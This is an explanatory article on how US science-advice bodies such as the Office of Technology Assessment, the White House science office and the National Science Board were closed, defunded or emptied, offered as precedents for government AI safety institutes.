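# Abolished and defunded science-advice bodies as precedents for AI safety institutes

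## Science-advice bodies and the ways they end

A science-advice body is an office, council or committee that mainly produces technical analysis or advice for government. Some are panels of outside experts who meet a few times a year, and others are offices of salaried analysts. The United States has had such bodies since at least 1863, when Congress chartered the National Academy of Sciences and directed it to report on any scientific subject a department asked about, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. Governments have closed such bodies, cut off their money or dismissed their members, and have sometimes brought them back years later. Which ones last, and why, has recently become a practical question for people at AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced AI models.

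Hoffman, Ottersen and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Systematic Understanding of How to Institutionally Design Scientific Advisory Committees*, define a scientific advisory committee as a group with relevant expertise that advises decision-makers mainly on the basis of research evidence. This definition excludes research ethics boards, because their advice does not always rest on the natural or social sciences. It also excludes anyone who makes decisions, which distinguishes advisers from related parts of government.

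The US Department of Energy has both a research funder and a committee that advises it. The funder is the Office of Science, which Gil (2026), the department's under secretary for science, calls the largest federal sponsor of fundamental research in the physical sciences. The Office of Science Advisory Committee gives that office the views of outside scientists on its programs, and the department's *Advisory Committee Charter* limits the committee's duties to ones "solely advisory in nature". A regulator, unlike an adviser, can make decisions that bind others, as the US Fish and Wildlife Service does when it designates critical habitat for endangered species.

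The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, recommends clearly separating advisory and decision-making roles, but the US National Science Board has both. It writes reports on the state of American science for the president and Congress, and it approves the budget of the National Science Foundation, a large funder of basic research. This dual role became a liability in 2026, when President Trump dismissed the whole board. The White House defended the move on constitutional grounds, citing *Arthrex*, a Supreme Court ruling on which officials need Senate confirmation. Julia Phillips, one of the dismissed members, told the American Institute of Physics that the board knew of the ruling and had taken care to present its positions as recommendations. Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, called the constitutional argument dubious.

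### Founding instruments

How a science-advice body was created determines who can lawfully end it. A statute is the strongest basis, because only another law can undo it. Congress passed a statute creating the National Science Board in 1950 and another in 1972 creating the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), whose analysts studied the effects of new technology for Congress.

The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a panel of outside experts that dates from 1990, exists by executive order, which needs only the president's signature. The order that set up its current version, the White House's *President’s Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2025), revokes the order that President Biden issued for the previous version in 2021. Under the new order, the council expires after two years unless the president extends it. He extended it early, through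 a second order in September 2025 that is recorded in the editors' notes in the Federal Register (2025).

Cabinet members and departments can also create bodies on their own authority. The Energy Department's advisory committee is one example. Under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, such committees lapse by default after two years unless someone renews them. In Canada, the closest equivalent to an executive order is an order in council, which the cabinet makes and the governor general signs. A later cabinet can reverse it with another order.

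All of these except the statute produce executive creations, which are bodies that their founder, or a successor in the same office, can end. A legislature can later codify an executive creation by giving it a law of its own, and advocates of a threatened body often want this badly. In the United States, though, a founding law doesn't provide money, which limits how much codification protects a body.

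### Authorization and appropriation

Congress normally has to authorize a federal body and then appropriate money for it before the body can operate. The Congressional Research Service's *Authorization of Appropriations* describes an authorization as a provision of law that defines what the government may do. It can create an agency, continue a program or set rules for either, but it supplies no funds. An appropriation lets an agency take on commitments and pay them from the Treasury, for stated purposes and usually for a stated period. The House wrote this separation into its rules in the 1830s, after policy disputes had delayed spending bills, and the Senate did the same in 1850. The Congressional Research Service's *The Appropriations Process* calls the process "characteristically annual", so even a body with a permanent founding law needs Congress to approve its funding every year.

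People use "authorization" for two kinds of law. One, which lawyers call the organic statute, creates the body. The other only permits Congress to fund the body later and offers guidance on that funding, as *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations* explains. This permission can expire while the organic statute stays in force, and Congress may keep funding the body anyway, so a headline that an agency's authorization has expired may mean very little. The Congressional Research Service's *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process* cites the government's auditors for the principle that an enacted appropriation in effect carries its own authorization. Several programs under the Violence Against Women Act received money for 2011 in this way.

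Congress can decline to fund a body without repealing the law that created it. The body then still exists legally but has no money, and it generally cannot use funds that Congress appropriated for another purpose.

A defunded body's legal duties remain in force, which protects some agencies. Courts have held the Fish and Wildlife Service to its habitat duties even when it pleaded a lack of funds. In 1886 the Supreme Court let John Langston, the US representative to Haiti, sue for the full $7,500 salary that a statute promised him, although Congress had appropriated only $5,000. Both cases had a plaintiff with something definite to claim. It is hard to see who would sue over a technology assessment that nobody wrote. A science-advice body's remaining duties are therefore almost unenforceable, though they do spare a later Congress from having to write a new law to re-establish it.

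Advice bodies created by the executive branch have an additional funding weakness. Under House rules, an executive order alone does not authorize an appropriation, so a body without a statute tends to depend on whatever its parent department can spare from broader funds. Congress can waive the rule, and it sometimes names such a body in a spending bill anyway.

### How bodies end

Repeal is the cleanest way to end a statutory body because it removes the founding law, but opponents seldom need to go that far. Defunding achieves most of the same result through a spending bill that Congress has to pass anyway. Congress defunded the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1995 without repealing the act that created it. That act was still law when the Congressional Research Service reviewed the history in 2020, and to reopen the office, Congress would have had to appropriate money and reconstitute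 two oversight and advisory boards.

The executive branch can end an advisory body it created with as little as a notice on a website. The Department of Energy ended its Fusion Energy Sciences Advisory Committee on August 8, 2025, and said that a new body would take over the committee's unfinished assignments, which made the case a merger as well. McKenzie (2025), in *DOE Consolidates Office of Science Advisory Committees*, reported that the department had replaced six discipline-specific committees with this one. The department said that the new committee would adopt the core functions of the old six, but this is its own account of its own decision, and one panel for the whole Office of Science has to cover fields that used to have a panel each. The department announced the new committee only on September 30, more than seven weeks after the fusion committee ended.

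A government can also keep an advisory body but dismiss its members. On April 24, 2026, all 22 members of the National Science Board received emails ending their appointments immediately, according to Scientific American's *Entire NSF science advisory board fired by Trump administration*. Congress had staggered the members' six-year terms to prevent complete turnover. The dismissals did not dissolve the board, which only Congress can do. The Trump administration had dismissed all 17 members of the federal vaccine advisory committee the year before.

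Vacancies can also end an advisory body, but more slowly and with less notice. President Trump re-founded PCAST in January 2025 but did not name its first members until late March 2026, according to the White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors* (2026). For fourteen months the council existed mostly on paper, and Trump extended its life before he appointed anyone to it. Funding agencies can also go without permanent leaders. FedScoop's *Senate Democrats demand hearing for NSF director pick before committee vote* reported in November 2026 that NSF had had no permanent director since April 2025 and that its chief of staff was performing the duties. An empty seat may reflect hostility, a stalled Senate or neglect, and these are difficult to tell apart from outside.

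The last way a government can end a science-advice body is to give it a new name and a new mission. Governments often rename offices, and a new name alone doesn't end a body if its staff still work on the same questions for the same readers. The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and it is debatable whether that change ended the institute.

### Four counts of survival

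After any of these events, "did it survive?" has no single answer. Four counts help:

- Legal existence: the founding instrument is still in force.
- Budget: the body has money of its own this year.
- Function: somebody still does the same analysis for the same users, under whatever name.
- Staff: the people who did the work still do it, there or at a successor. For a committee, this mostly means the members.

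In this hypothetical example, a legislature passes a law creating a Coastal Risk Office to write reports on flood danger. Every step in the office's history has a real counterpart.

| Year and event | Legal existence | Budget | Function | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: the office opens | Yes | $10 million | Flood reports | 40 analysts |
| 5: the legislature appropriates nothing | Yes | None | None | None |
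| 6: the national audit office takes up flood reports | Yes | None | Yes, at the audit office | 12 of the 40, at the audit office |
| 10: the legislature funds the old office again, to promote coastal building | Yes | $4 million | Only at the audit office | The same 12, at the audit office; the old office hires new people |

In year 6, the Coastal Risk Office would still exist in law but would not appear in the budget. Twenty-eight analysts would have had to find other work, though a legislator who reads the flood reports might have noticed little beyond a missing year. Year 10 is the most misleading, because any directory of government offices would list the office as active even though nobody there would be doing the job the legislature created it to do.

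Defunding, merger and dismissal affect different aspects of a science-advice body: its legal existence, budget, function and staff. Defunding ends the budget, function and staff but leaves the body legally in place. A merger can end the legal body while its work continues elsewhere. Dismissal removes only the people, at least on paper. The National Science Board kept its statute and duties but had no one left to carry them out. Anyone who says that a body "survived" should therefore specify in which respect. Legal existence is probably the least informative of the four for someone deciding whether to take a job there.

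### AI safety institutes and the limits of the comparison

AI safety institutes test advanced AI models and study their risks. The US institute is a center within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement laboratory, which now often writes "SI", for super intelligence, when describing the center's work. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists that work as voluntary agreements with developers, unclassified evaluations of dangerous capabilities in areas such as cybersecurity and chemical weapons, and help with voluntary standards. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reported more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. In late November the center had a draft out for public comment, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven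 Uplift* (NIST, 2026). The center relies on agreements with the companies whose models it tests and gives its findings to others who decide, so it is much closer to an adviser than a regulator. Its staff have good reason to study what happened to earlier advisers, because the Commerce Secretary decided to remake the center in 2025 without an act of Congress (NIST, 2025). The comparison is only partial, since people who test models for a living have more in common with OTA's salaried analysts than with the outside members of a board that meets five times a year. For those members, dismissal is an insult and a loss of influence but rarely a loss of livelihood.

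The larger difficulty is that there are few well-documented cases, and they come from different countries and decades, each with its own politics. Hoffman and colleagues found that most relevant work on scientific advisory committees consisted of case studies and opinion pieces, and they were asking what makes a committee effective rather than how long it lasts.

The record also overrepresents closures. A closure leaves behind a law or an order, newspaper stories, and often some angry former members willing to talk, while a routine charter renewal leaves only an entry in a register. The United States had more than 900 federal advisory committees in 2006, and hardly anyone writes the history of one that simply kept meeting. A reader who works only from the famous cases will think these bodies are more fragile than they are. That reader also cannot calculate a hazard rate, the chance that a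 body existing at the start of a year ends during it, because the denominator must include the bodies that continued. Some endings are missing from the record too. If the president had never appointed anyone to PCAST, there would have been no announcement, and its order would still have been in force.

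## The White House science office, abolished in 1973 and rebuilt by law in 1976

Scientists have had a formal place in the White House since 1957, apart from a gap of about three years in the 1970s. That year President Eisenhower appointed a special assistant for science and brought a panel of outside scientists, the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC), into the White House, according to a background note in the Ford Library. President Kennedy added a salaried staff in 1962, the Office of Science and Technology (OST). OST had only a dozen or so scientists, but several hundred more sat on PSAC's specialist panels, according to *Advice and Dissent*, a book about scientists who advise governments. Their main job was to give the president and his budget office independent advice, as a check on proposals from agencies with an interest in the outcome.

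Kennedy created OST through the White House's *Reorganization Plan No. 2 of 1962*. Under a general law, a president could send Congress a reorganization plan, which took effect unless Congress objected in time. Congress therefore allowed OST to exist without passing a law specifically to create it.

### How Nixon closed it

President Nixon eliminated the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC) first. In the fall of 1972, its members met to discuss how to improve their relations with him and learned that the committee was finished. Guyford Stever, then director of the National Science Foundation (NSF), recalls arriving late and running into the physicist Luis Alvarez, who told him, "We've been fired" (*In War and Peace*, 2002). Nixon needed no legal instrument to end the committee. He accepted the members' pro forma resignations and appointed no replacements, according to the Congressional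 Research Service's *Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)* (2020).

OST took a little longer to close. The science adviser, Edward David, resigned on January 3, 1973. Nine days later, Treasury Secretary George Shultz told Stever that OST would close and that NSF would inherit many of its functions. At lunch the next day, Stever told Shultz and the budget director, Roy Ash, that the government still needed something like PSAC. They replied that this would not happen.

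On January 26 Nixon sent Congress *Reorganization Plan No. 1 of 1973*, which abolished OST from July 1 and transferred its legal functions to the director of NSF. For advice on military technology, Nixon said in his message that he would instead draw mainly on the Defense Department, though he could order independent studies through the National Security Council.

Congress had 60 days to object. A subcommittee of the House Government Operations Committee held a hearing on February 26, but Congress let the plan through with so little comment that Stever was close to shock. One congressman told him he guessed the president could organize his White House any way he wanted.

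### Dissent or streamlining?

The usual explanation for the abolition is that Nixon was punishing his advisers for public dissent. In 1969 he asked for money to build Safeguard, a missile defense system, and several former science advisers and members of the President's Science Advisory Committee testified against it. One senator said he could not find a former presidential science adviser who favored deployment.

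The government-backed supersonic airliner caused a similar quarrel. Nixon had asked a group led by the physicist Richard Garwin for a report on the airliner, then refused to release it. In April 1970 Nixon's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, wrote to Representative Henry Reuss that it would be unfortunate to leave the impression that the report was highly critical. *Advice and Dissent* concludes that DuBridge evidently meant to deceive Reuss about the report's findings. Garwin publicly opposed both projects, and Peace Magazine's *Richard L. Garwin, 1928-2025* judges that this was probably a significant reason PSAC ended.

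Nixon said he closed OST because he wanted a much smaller Executive Office of the President, the group of staff agencies around the White House. His plan fits that aim, since it also closed the Office of Emergency Preparedness, a civil defense council and the National Aeronautics and Space Council. Nixon's own vice president chaired the space council, so it is hard to read the whole plan as revenge on disloyal scientists. But Nixon claimed savings of only a little over $2 million a year from closing OST and the space council together.

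Stever describes a longer decline, and thinks it simplistic to blame missile defense alone. Under Eisenhower, the science advisers were almost the only people in the White House working on national security. Kennedy then enlarged the staff of the National Security Council, which took over that work, while the science office took on environmental, food and energy questions that analysis seldom settled. President Johnson's circle lost confidence in the scientists during the Vietnam War. Vice President Nelson Rockefeller was harsher in a later memo to Ford. He thought OST's staff had failed to fit into White House policymaking, and had become less useful to the president as their allegiance to the scientific community grew.

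Streamlining and dissent probably explain different parts of the closure. Streamlining explains fairly well why OST was abolished, and the office's earlier decline helps explain why so few people in Congress defended it. But streamlining is a poor explanation for the end of PSAC, because its members were outsiders and dismissing them hardly shrank the White House staff. Dissent seems to have been fatal mainly to PSAC, whose members could speak in public as private citizens. Stever found afterward that people in the White House detested even the committee's name. Ford later agreed to restore a science office but not PSAC, because he knew about the political problems that had ended it.

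### Where the work and the people went

Stever became science adviser in July 1973 while still running NSF. Scientists complained that he had two full-time jobs and would have to reach the president through Shultz. The administration responded by promising him direct access to the president and a role in classified national security questions. He set up a Science and Technology Policy Office inside NSF and hired Russell Drew, a naval officer who had been running a research office in London, to lead it.

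Few of the old staff moved to NSF. Stever tried to recruit several people from OST but had "not much luck", because many were bitter and others thought that moving from the White House to NSF was a step down. He does not record where they went. One of them, David Beckler, published an essay in 1974 called "The Precarious Life of Science in the White House". On the four counts of survival, OST lost its legal existence, its budget and most of its staff, but kept much of its civilian function.

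At least one of OST's unfinished projects, a report on chemicals and health, was also published. The White House was nervous about publishing it because its data on environmental costs might hurt a weak economy, but Stever pressed the budget office until it released the report.

As the Watergate scandal spread through the White House, he told friends it was good that science had moved elsewhere.

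### What the 1976 act fixed and what it left open

Gerald Ford became president on August 9, 1974. Four days later he told Stever that he wanted the White House science office back and wanted Congress to create it, so that in principle no later president could abolish it as Nixon had. An options paper in the Ford Library describes steady pressure from scientific leaders and sets out three possibilities: a council of advisers, an office or a single adviser.

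The law took another 21 months. The domestic policy staff, many of them holdovers from Nixon's time, were reluctant to give up control to a new office. In the Senate, Edward Kennedy first won approval for a three-person council. He later proposed that the office's director set funding levels for federal science programs and that the president have to give reasons for rejecting them. The administration would not accept a director who preempted the president on funding. The bill Ford signed on May 11, 1976, created the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) under a single director. Stever took the job that August, after a 78–6 Senate vote, and brought Drew with him from NSF.

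The 1976 act establishes the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) in law, requires the Senate to confirm its director, and lists its duties. The director advises the president on the scientific side of major issues, evaluates the federal research effort and helps with research budgets, but has no direct authority over other agencies or the budget office.

The act leaves much else to the president. He may appoint "not more than four" associate directors, so he may appoint none. He can organize the office as he likes. He can also decide whether to make the director an Assistant to the President or give that title to somebody else. The title usually brings better access and does not require a Senate vote.

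Even the statutory parts were not entirely safe. President Carter used the White House's *Reorganization Plan No. 1 of 1977* (1977) to take away several functions that the act had given OSTP. The same plan abolished the President's Committee on Science and Technology, a panel of outside experts that the act had also created, effective February 1978, as CustomsMobile's *Abolition of President's Committee on Science and Technology; Transfer of Functions* records. Nixon had used the same instrument against OST. A founding law protected a body from a president acting alone, but its protection was much weaker when Congress had given presidents a general power to reorganize and then did not object. Ending the committee may have done little harm, because by Stever's account it had delivered its recommendations in under a quarter of its planned life.

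Successive presidents have re-founded PCAST, today's outside panel, by executive order since 1990, while the statutory committee lasted less than two years. PCAST has probably lasted because each president can fill it with his own people and so has little reason to abolish it. The Energy Department has funded it since fiscal 2012, with modest amounts ranging from $217,000 in 2013 to $812,000 in 2020. Some experts complain that PCAST has too little influence on policy, and according to Peace Magazine's obituary of Garwin, it has never matched the PSAC of the early Cold War.

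### OSTP's size since the 1990s

OSTP's staff are hard to count because Congress pays for only some of them. Most of the rest are on loan, either as detailees from other federal agencies, which usually keep paying them, or on temporary assignment from universities, nonprofits and similar organizations. Fellows are often paid by scientific societies or foundations. Budget documents count only the posts that OSTP funds itself, in full-time equivalents (FTE), where one FTE is a year's work by one full-time employee.

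The figures below come from the Congressional Research Service's 2020 report, its 2023 publication *The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy*, and *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science*, the House Science Committee's briefing for a July 2026 hearing. A dash marks a figure missing from all three.

| Administration | Staff | OSTP's own appropriation | Senate-confirmed leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
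| Clinton, 1993–2001 | About 60 on loan near the end, roughly two-thirds of the total | Peaked in fiscal 1993, after inflation | 10 associate directors |
| G. W. Bush, 2001–2009 | 30–40 on loan each year, more than half of the total | About $5.2 million in fiscal 2008 | 3 associate directors |
| Obama, 2009–2017 | About 30 on loan at the start and 70 at the end, roughly two-thirds of the total | Cut by $2.1 million in fiscal 2012; about $5.5 million from 2014 | 5 associate directors |
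| Trump, 2017–2021 | 71 in February 2020, of whom 43 were on loan | About $5.5 million | Director from January 2019; 1 associate director |
| Biden, 2021–2025 | 136 in October 2022; 26 FTE in fiscal 2022 | — | Second director of the term from September 2022; no associate directors by July 2023 |
| Trump, 2025– | 24 FTE in fiscal 2025; an estimated 33 in 2026 | $7.965 million in fiscal 2025 and 2026 | Director from March 2025 |

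News coverage in 2017 described OSTP emptying out after Trump took office. The counts in the table are consistent with a fall in staffing but don't show how far it fell in that first year. At the end of Obama's presidency, OSTP had about 70 people on loan, which implies a total of around 100. Three years later the total was 71. OSTP's appropriation stayed at about $5.5 million over the same period, so a budget cut cannot explain the drop.

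Although the act requires the office to have a director, the post was also empty for nearly two years, until the Senate confirmed Kelvin Droegemeier in January 2019. Trump did not make Droegemeier an Assistant to the President either.

The office's associate director posts are routinely vacant. Clinton, whose first director, John Gibbons, came from the Office of Technology Assessment, was the only president after 1993 to have four confirmed associate directors at once. The Congressional Research Service found that the office had all four for only about five of its first 45 years. Biden's directors instead used deputies who did not need Senate confirmation. These deputies ran the policy teams anyway, so the vacancies may matter less than they appear to, though the deputies may have had less influence with confirmed officials in other agencies.

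Under Biden the office grew quickly, almost entirely by borrowing staff. OSTP expected to fund 23 full-time-equivalent positions in fiscal 2020 and funded 26 in 2022, while its total staff grew from 71 to 136. Borrowing so many staff also caused problems. In 2022 Politico reported that money from Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had helped pay for OSTP officials, and critics saw a conflict of interest because he had investments in fields the office worked on. Schmidt's philanthropic organization denied any undue influence and called OSTP "chronically underfunded".

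By 2026 the office's formal position was reasonably strong. The administration had asked Congress for the same $7.965 million for fiscal 2027, and for 33 full-time-equivalent staff. Michael Kratsios, who was confirmed as director two months into Trump's second term, was also an Assistant to the President. The hearing briefing's figure of 33 excludes people on loan, so comparing it with the 136 people of 2022 does not show that the office has shrunk.

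As Ford wanted, the act has kept OSTP in existence without a break for 50 years, under presidents of both parties. Congress has kept funding it, but in recent years for a few dozen posts at most. The rest of its staff has depended on how many people other organizations would lend and how many the White House wanted. Its influence has depended even more directly on the president. The Congressional Research Service attributes changes in the office's role to the president, the director and how well the two get along.

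When the office shrinks, detailees have jobs to go back to, because they keep the same employer, grade and pay while on loan. Fellows usually come for a year, most of them soon after a doctorate, and then have to find another job.

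## How Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in the fall of 1972, while President Nixon was getting rid of his outside science advisers. Nixon signed the Technology Assessment Act that October, and the office opened in early 1974. Support for it came partly from the environmental worries of the 1960s. Members of both parties had also come to distrust what the executive branch told them about missile defense and the supersonic airliner, and they wanted independent advice. Kunkle (1995), in *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?*, argues that this wish mattered most. Charles Mosher, a Republican on the House science committee, complained during the debate that federal agencies had Congress "constantly outmanned and outgunned".

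### A design for neutrality

The act put OTA under a board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties in each chamber. OTA's director sat on the board without a vote. The chair alternated between the House and the Senate with each new Congress. A separate council advised the board when asked. It consisted of ten outside experts and the heads of the Congressional Research Service and the General Accounting Office (GAO, the government's auditors).

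Requests for an OTA study could come only from a committee chair, the agency's board, or its director in consultation with the board. A chair could also forward a request from the committee's senior minority member. In practice OTA wanted that member's agreement to any request, and the board had to approve each study before work began, according to Keiper's *Science and Congress* (2005).

OTA's reports set out several options with their likely consequences and left the choice to Congress. Peter Blair, a former assistant director, recalls in Statecraft's *How to Assess the Future's Technologies* that OTA recommended a policy only in its first assessment and soon came to see that as a mistake. A full assessment usually took 18 months to two years and cost about half a million dollars. Small staff teams wrote most of them, with help from perhaps 2,000 outside experts a year. The Congressional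 Research Service counts about 750 OTA publications, including background papers, case studies and workshop proceedings as well as full assessments.

The office was not neutral at first, despite its balanced board. Board members placed their own aides on the staff. In 1977 a Republican quit the board and complained that Senator Edward Kennedy, its chairman, had made it a "one-man operation", which Kennedy denied. OTA's second director, Russell Peterson, ended the patronage even though one senator threatened to halve his budget. John Gibbons, who ran the office from 1979 to 1993, then rebuilt its reputation by keeping its work close to what committees asked for.

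In *The Politics of Expertise in Congress*, Bimber argues that the structure of political institutions shapes the strategies of the experts who work in them, and he uses OTA as his test case. OTA's history fits this explanation well, since its staff answered to both parties in both chambers and had good reason not to take sides. Kunkle, however, thought that OTA risked becoming invisible by staying out of controversy.

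### 143 staff or 200 jobs

OTA's last full-year appropriation, for fiscal 1995, was $21.3 million after Congress took back $0.7 million. News reports used the earlier figure of $22 million. The law had limited the office to 143 staff employees since fiscal 1985.

The Los Angeles Times' *Congress' Own 'Think Tank' Falls Victim to Cuts by GOP* reported that the closure eliminated "all 200 jobs", and Representative Henry Hyde spoke of 190 during the House debate. These numbers probably include contractors. OTA reported 143 employees every year from 1985 to 1991, then 193 in 1992, 210 in 1993 and 197 in 1994. The legal limit on staff had not changed, and the Congressional Research Service suspects that OTA had started counting contractors. So 143 is a better estimate of the staff posts lost, and 200 is closer to the number of people doing OTA's work.

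### From the 1994 election to the closure

In 1993, when Democrats still controlled both chambers, a handful of conservative Republicans tried and failed to end OTA's funding. The office was already under strain. About a year after Gibbons left to become President Clinton's science adviser, Reppert's *Internal Problems Confront OTA In Wake Of John Gibbons's Move* described reorganization and cost-cutting under his successor, the physician Roger Herdman.

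In November 1994 Republicans won both chambers of Congress, taking the House for the first time in four decades. Their campaign platform, the Contract with America, included pledges to cut Congress's own spending. By early December their leaders had announced that they intended to eliminate OTA.

Senator Connie Mack of Florida, who chaired the Senate subcommittee that wrote Congress's own budget, held a hearing on OTA and GAO on May 26, 1995. Fellow Republicans Orrin Hatch and Charles Grassley defended OTA, as did Kennedy. According to AIP's *Pessimistic Outlook for Office of Technology Assessment* (1995), Mack spoke well of the office's work but objected that other bodies did some of the same research and that some of its studies were not strictly about technology. Herdman offered to accept a smaller budget. Mack said afterward that he had heard all the arguments before and that none had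 changed his mind. On June 8 the corresponding House subcommittee voted to eliminate the office.

Amo Houghton, a New York Republican who would have chaired OTA's board if the office had survived, led the effort in the House to save it. His amendment would have moved most of OTA's money and analysts into the Congressional Research Service. It would have cut 50 of the 190 jobs and reduced the budget from $22 million to $15 million.

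Accounts conflict on what happened to the amendment. The Congressional Research Service writes in its history that the amendment did not pass. But the same history quotes a 1995 Senate Appropriations Committee report that says the House had adopted an amendment transferring OTA's functions. The senators had the House's bill in front of them, so they were probably right, which would mean the transfer died later. The committee opposed the transfer because it feared that absorbing such a different organization would "substantially harm" the Congressional Research Service, a reason that had little to do with OTA's merits. Senator Daniel Inouye argued on the floor for keeping OTA, saying that GAO employed auditors rather than scientists and that all the surviving agencies faced cuts of their own.

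The House and Senate negotiators who settled the final bill provided severance for the staff and wrote of "the elimination of the OTA". Clinton called the bill disciplined but vetoed it, objecting only that Congress was taking care of its own business before the public's. The same provisions later became law in a second bill. They gave OTA $3.6 million to close down, and its funding stopped after February 1996.

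OTA closed on Friday, September 29, 1995, the last working day of the fiscal year. The week before, Leary (1995) reported in *Congress's Science Agency Prepares to Close Its Doors* that most of the staff had stayed to finish what they could, and that Herdman expected to release 60 to 65 reports that year instead of the usual 50 or so. The 1972 act has not been repealed, so on paper OTA still has a board, a director's post and the right to demand information from any federal agency.

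### Why Congress chose OTA

OTA had few supporters outside the committees. Blair told Statecraft that a third of the members were new in 1995 and neither knew nor cared what OTA was. The committee chairs did know it, but the Democrats had just lost the chairmanships in the election. Robert Walker, the Republican who took over the House Science Committee, was a critic of the office. House leaders never formally appointed their six members to OTA's board that year, so the senators ran the board alone until OTA closed. Gibbons told Leary, "If you belong to everyone, you belong to no one." Only committees could order studies, which protected OTA from a flood of requests but also meant that most members had never received anything they had asked for from the office. All this explains why so few people fought for OTA, though not why anyone wanted to close it.

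The need to save money only weakly explains why Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). OTA cost less than 1 percent of the $2.4 billion that Congress spent on itself, at a time when Senate leaders wanted to cut $200 million. The General Accounting Office, with a budget of $449 million, faced a 25 percent cut. Its head accepted the cut and asked only for two years to make it, and Senator Connie Mack seemed to approve. OTA's director, Roger Herdman, made a similar offer, but Congress closed the agency anyway. Representative Amo Houghton's alternative would have saved $7 million, so closing OTA outright saved only another $15 million, or about 0.6 percent of the legislative budget.

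That sum alone seems too small to explain the fight. Blair thinks closing OTA also mattered because it let supporters of the Contract with America say that they had eliminated an entire agency. The Los Angeles Times described OTA at the time as the first of several agencies that Republicans wanted to abolish completely, including the Commerce Department. The closure earned them little. Bimber, whom Keiper quotes, found that the press mostly treated it either as short-sighted or as the loss of a congressional perk, like free ice deliveries.

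Even OTA's supporters complained that it was slow. Walker said its reports often arrived after Congress had made the decision. Herdman admitted that this sometimes happened, though his staff also gave interim reports and testified 38 times in 1994. Former staff reply that they worked on "termites in the basement" problems, which come back to Congress year after year. Slowness was a fair criticism, but it probably didn't decide the matter, since Congress did not replace OTA with anything faster. It turned first to the National Academies, where a study took 18 months on average, often after six to nine months of contracting. Congressional requests to the Academies rose from the usual 22 or so per two-year Congress to 59 in 1997–98, then fell back.

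The official reason for closing OTA was that it duplicated the work of other agencies. Representative Ron Packard, who managed the spending bill in the House, said that the Congressional Research Service and GAO "can do the same thing as OTA". Opponents had made the same charge before OTA was created in 1972, and Jim Sasser, a Democratic senator, repeated it in 1979. The agencies that were supposed to take over the work disagreed. GAO's head, Charles Bowsher, told the Los Angeles Times that his staff lacked the expertise for most of OTA's high-technology reports, and a Congressional Research Service manager said that her agency could not duplicate the office either. Both agencies were short of money and had reason to refuse extra work. Even so, Congress began paying GAO to learn technology assessment in 2001, which suggests that GAO had not already been doing the same job.

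Mack's complaint that OTA had strayed from technology was fairer. One of its best-known late reports was about drug companies' finances. Kunkle also thought that avoiding disputes had made OTA more like the Congressional Research Service than its founders intended. If OTA made its studies shorter and quicker, as Walker wanted, there would be even less reason to keep the two agencies separate.

### The charge of bias

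Republicans in 1995 publicly criticized OTA mostly for duplication and delay. According to Keiper, who favored creating a successor, many of their leaders and staff privately thought OTA was too liberal to keep funding.

Critics argued that the office leaned Democratic. Emilio Daddario, a Democratic congressman, had proposed it and become its first director, and Kennedy was its leading patron. Peterson was a very liberal Republican when he took over as director, and he later changed parties. Gibbons was close to Al Gore and took several senior OTA staff with him to the Clinton White House. Some former staff estimated that 80 to 90 percent of their colleagues were Democrats. One said that analysts who disliked an idea would collect every valid technical objection to it but find no evidence for the political, historical or economic reasons in its favor. Another wrote that the reports generally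 favored federal action over markets or the states.

Newt Gingrich, the Speaker of the House, called OTA a bureaucracy of mostly liberal Democrats that often gave bad advice. He also thought members of Congress should ask scientists directly. Blair answers that a member who gets conflicting advice from several experts needs someone independent to judge its quality, like a house inspector.

Some critics objected to OTA's approach rather than its politics. Richard Sclove argued in a report for the Woodrow Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, that the office encouraged a false belief that policy analysis can be objective. He wrote that choosing what to study and which effects to count already involves value judgments, and that OTA's style hid them.

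The most bitter dispute was over the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan to shoot down incoming missiles. In April 1984 OTA published a background paper on it by the physicist Ashton Carter, later a secretary of defense. Carter concluded that the chance of the system working as advertised was too remote to be a basis for national policy. His paper had not gone through OTA's usual advisory panels. That year the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, praised OTA's general quality control but accused at least one of OTA's divisions of trying to discredit the program, and the office of revealing sensitive information. Gibbons asked three experts to review the paper, and they told him not to withdraw it, though Heritage considered all three unsympathetic to missile defense.

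OTA's next report, in 1985, was more balanced but still skeptical. A third, in 1988, ran to about 900 pages in its classified version and found that the system might at best stop "a modest fraction" of Soviet missiles. Democrats used it to scale the program back, and Senator Jesse Helms called OTA's work on the subject "pernicious and distorted". Kunkle writes that the charge of leaking secrets did not hold up, but Representative Bill Posey repeated it 35 years later at a hearing recorded in *Experts Needed* (House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, 2020).

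This resentment probably made some Republican leaders more willing to choose OTA as a target in 1995, but they needed the votes of members who did not share it. The new House members could hardly have resented studies by an office they had never heard of. Hatch and Grassley both testified for OTA, although both had sat in the Senate during the whole missile-defense fight and Hatch had quarreled bitterly with Peterson in the 1970s. OTA's budget also kept growing after the 1984 paper and peaked, adjusted for inflation, in fiscal 1992, but this is weaker evidence because Democrats controlled the House throughout and could protect the office.

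Blair and Gibbons disagree about how much politics contributed to the office's closure. Blair, who ran OTA's energy program, says the argument over the missile-defense studies was largely technical and not the main cause. He blames the lack of a constituency, the symbolism and the slow reports. Gibbons saw more hostility. He told Leary in 1995 that some members were anti-science and did not want to look at issues factually, and in 2005 he warned that a revived OTA would not be safe if its studies kept proving "inconvenient to vested political interests". When the Statecraft interviewer put that warning to Blair, he said he now agreed with it but was not sure it had been true in the 1990s, when committees still cooperated across party lines.

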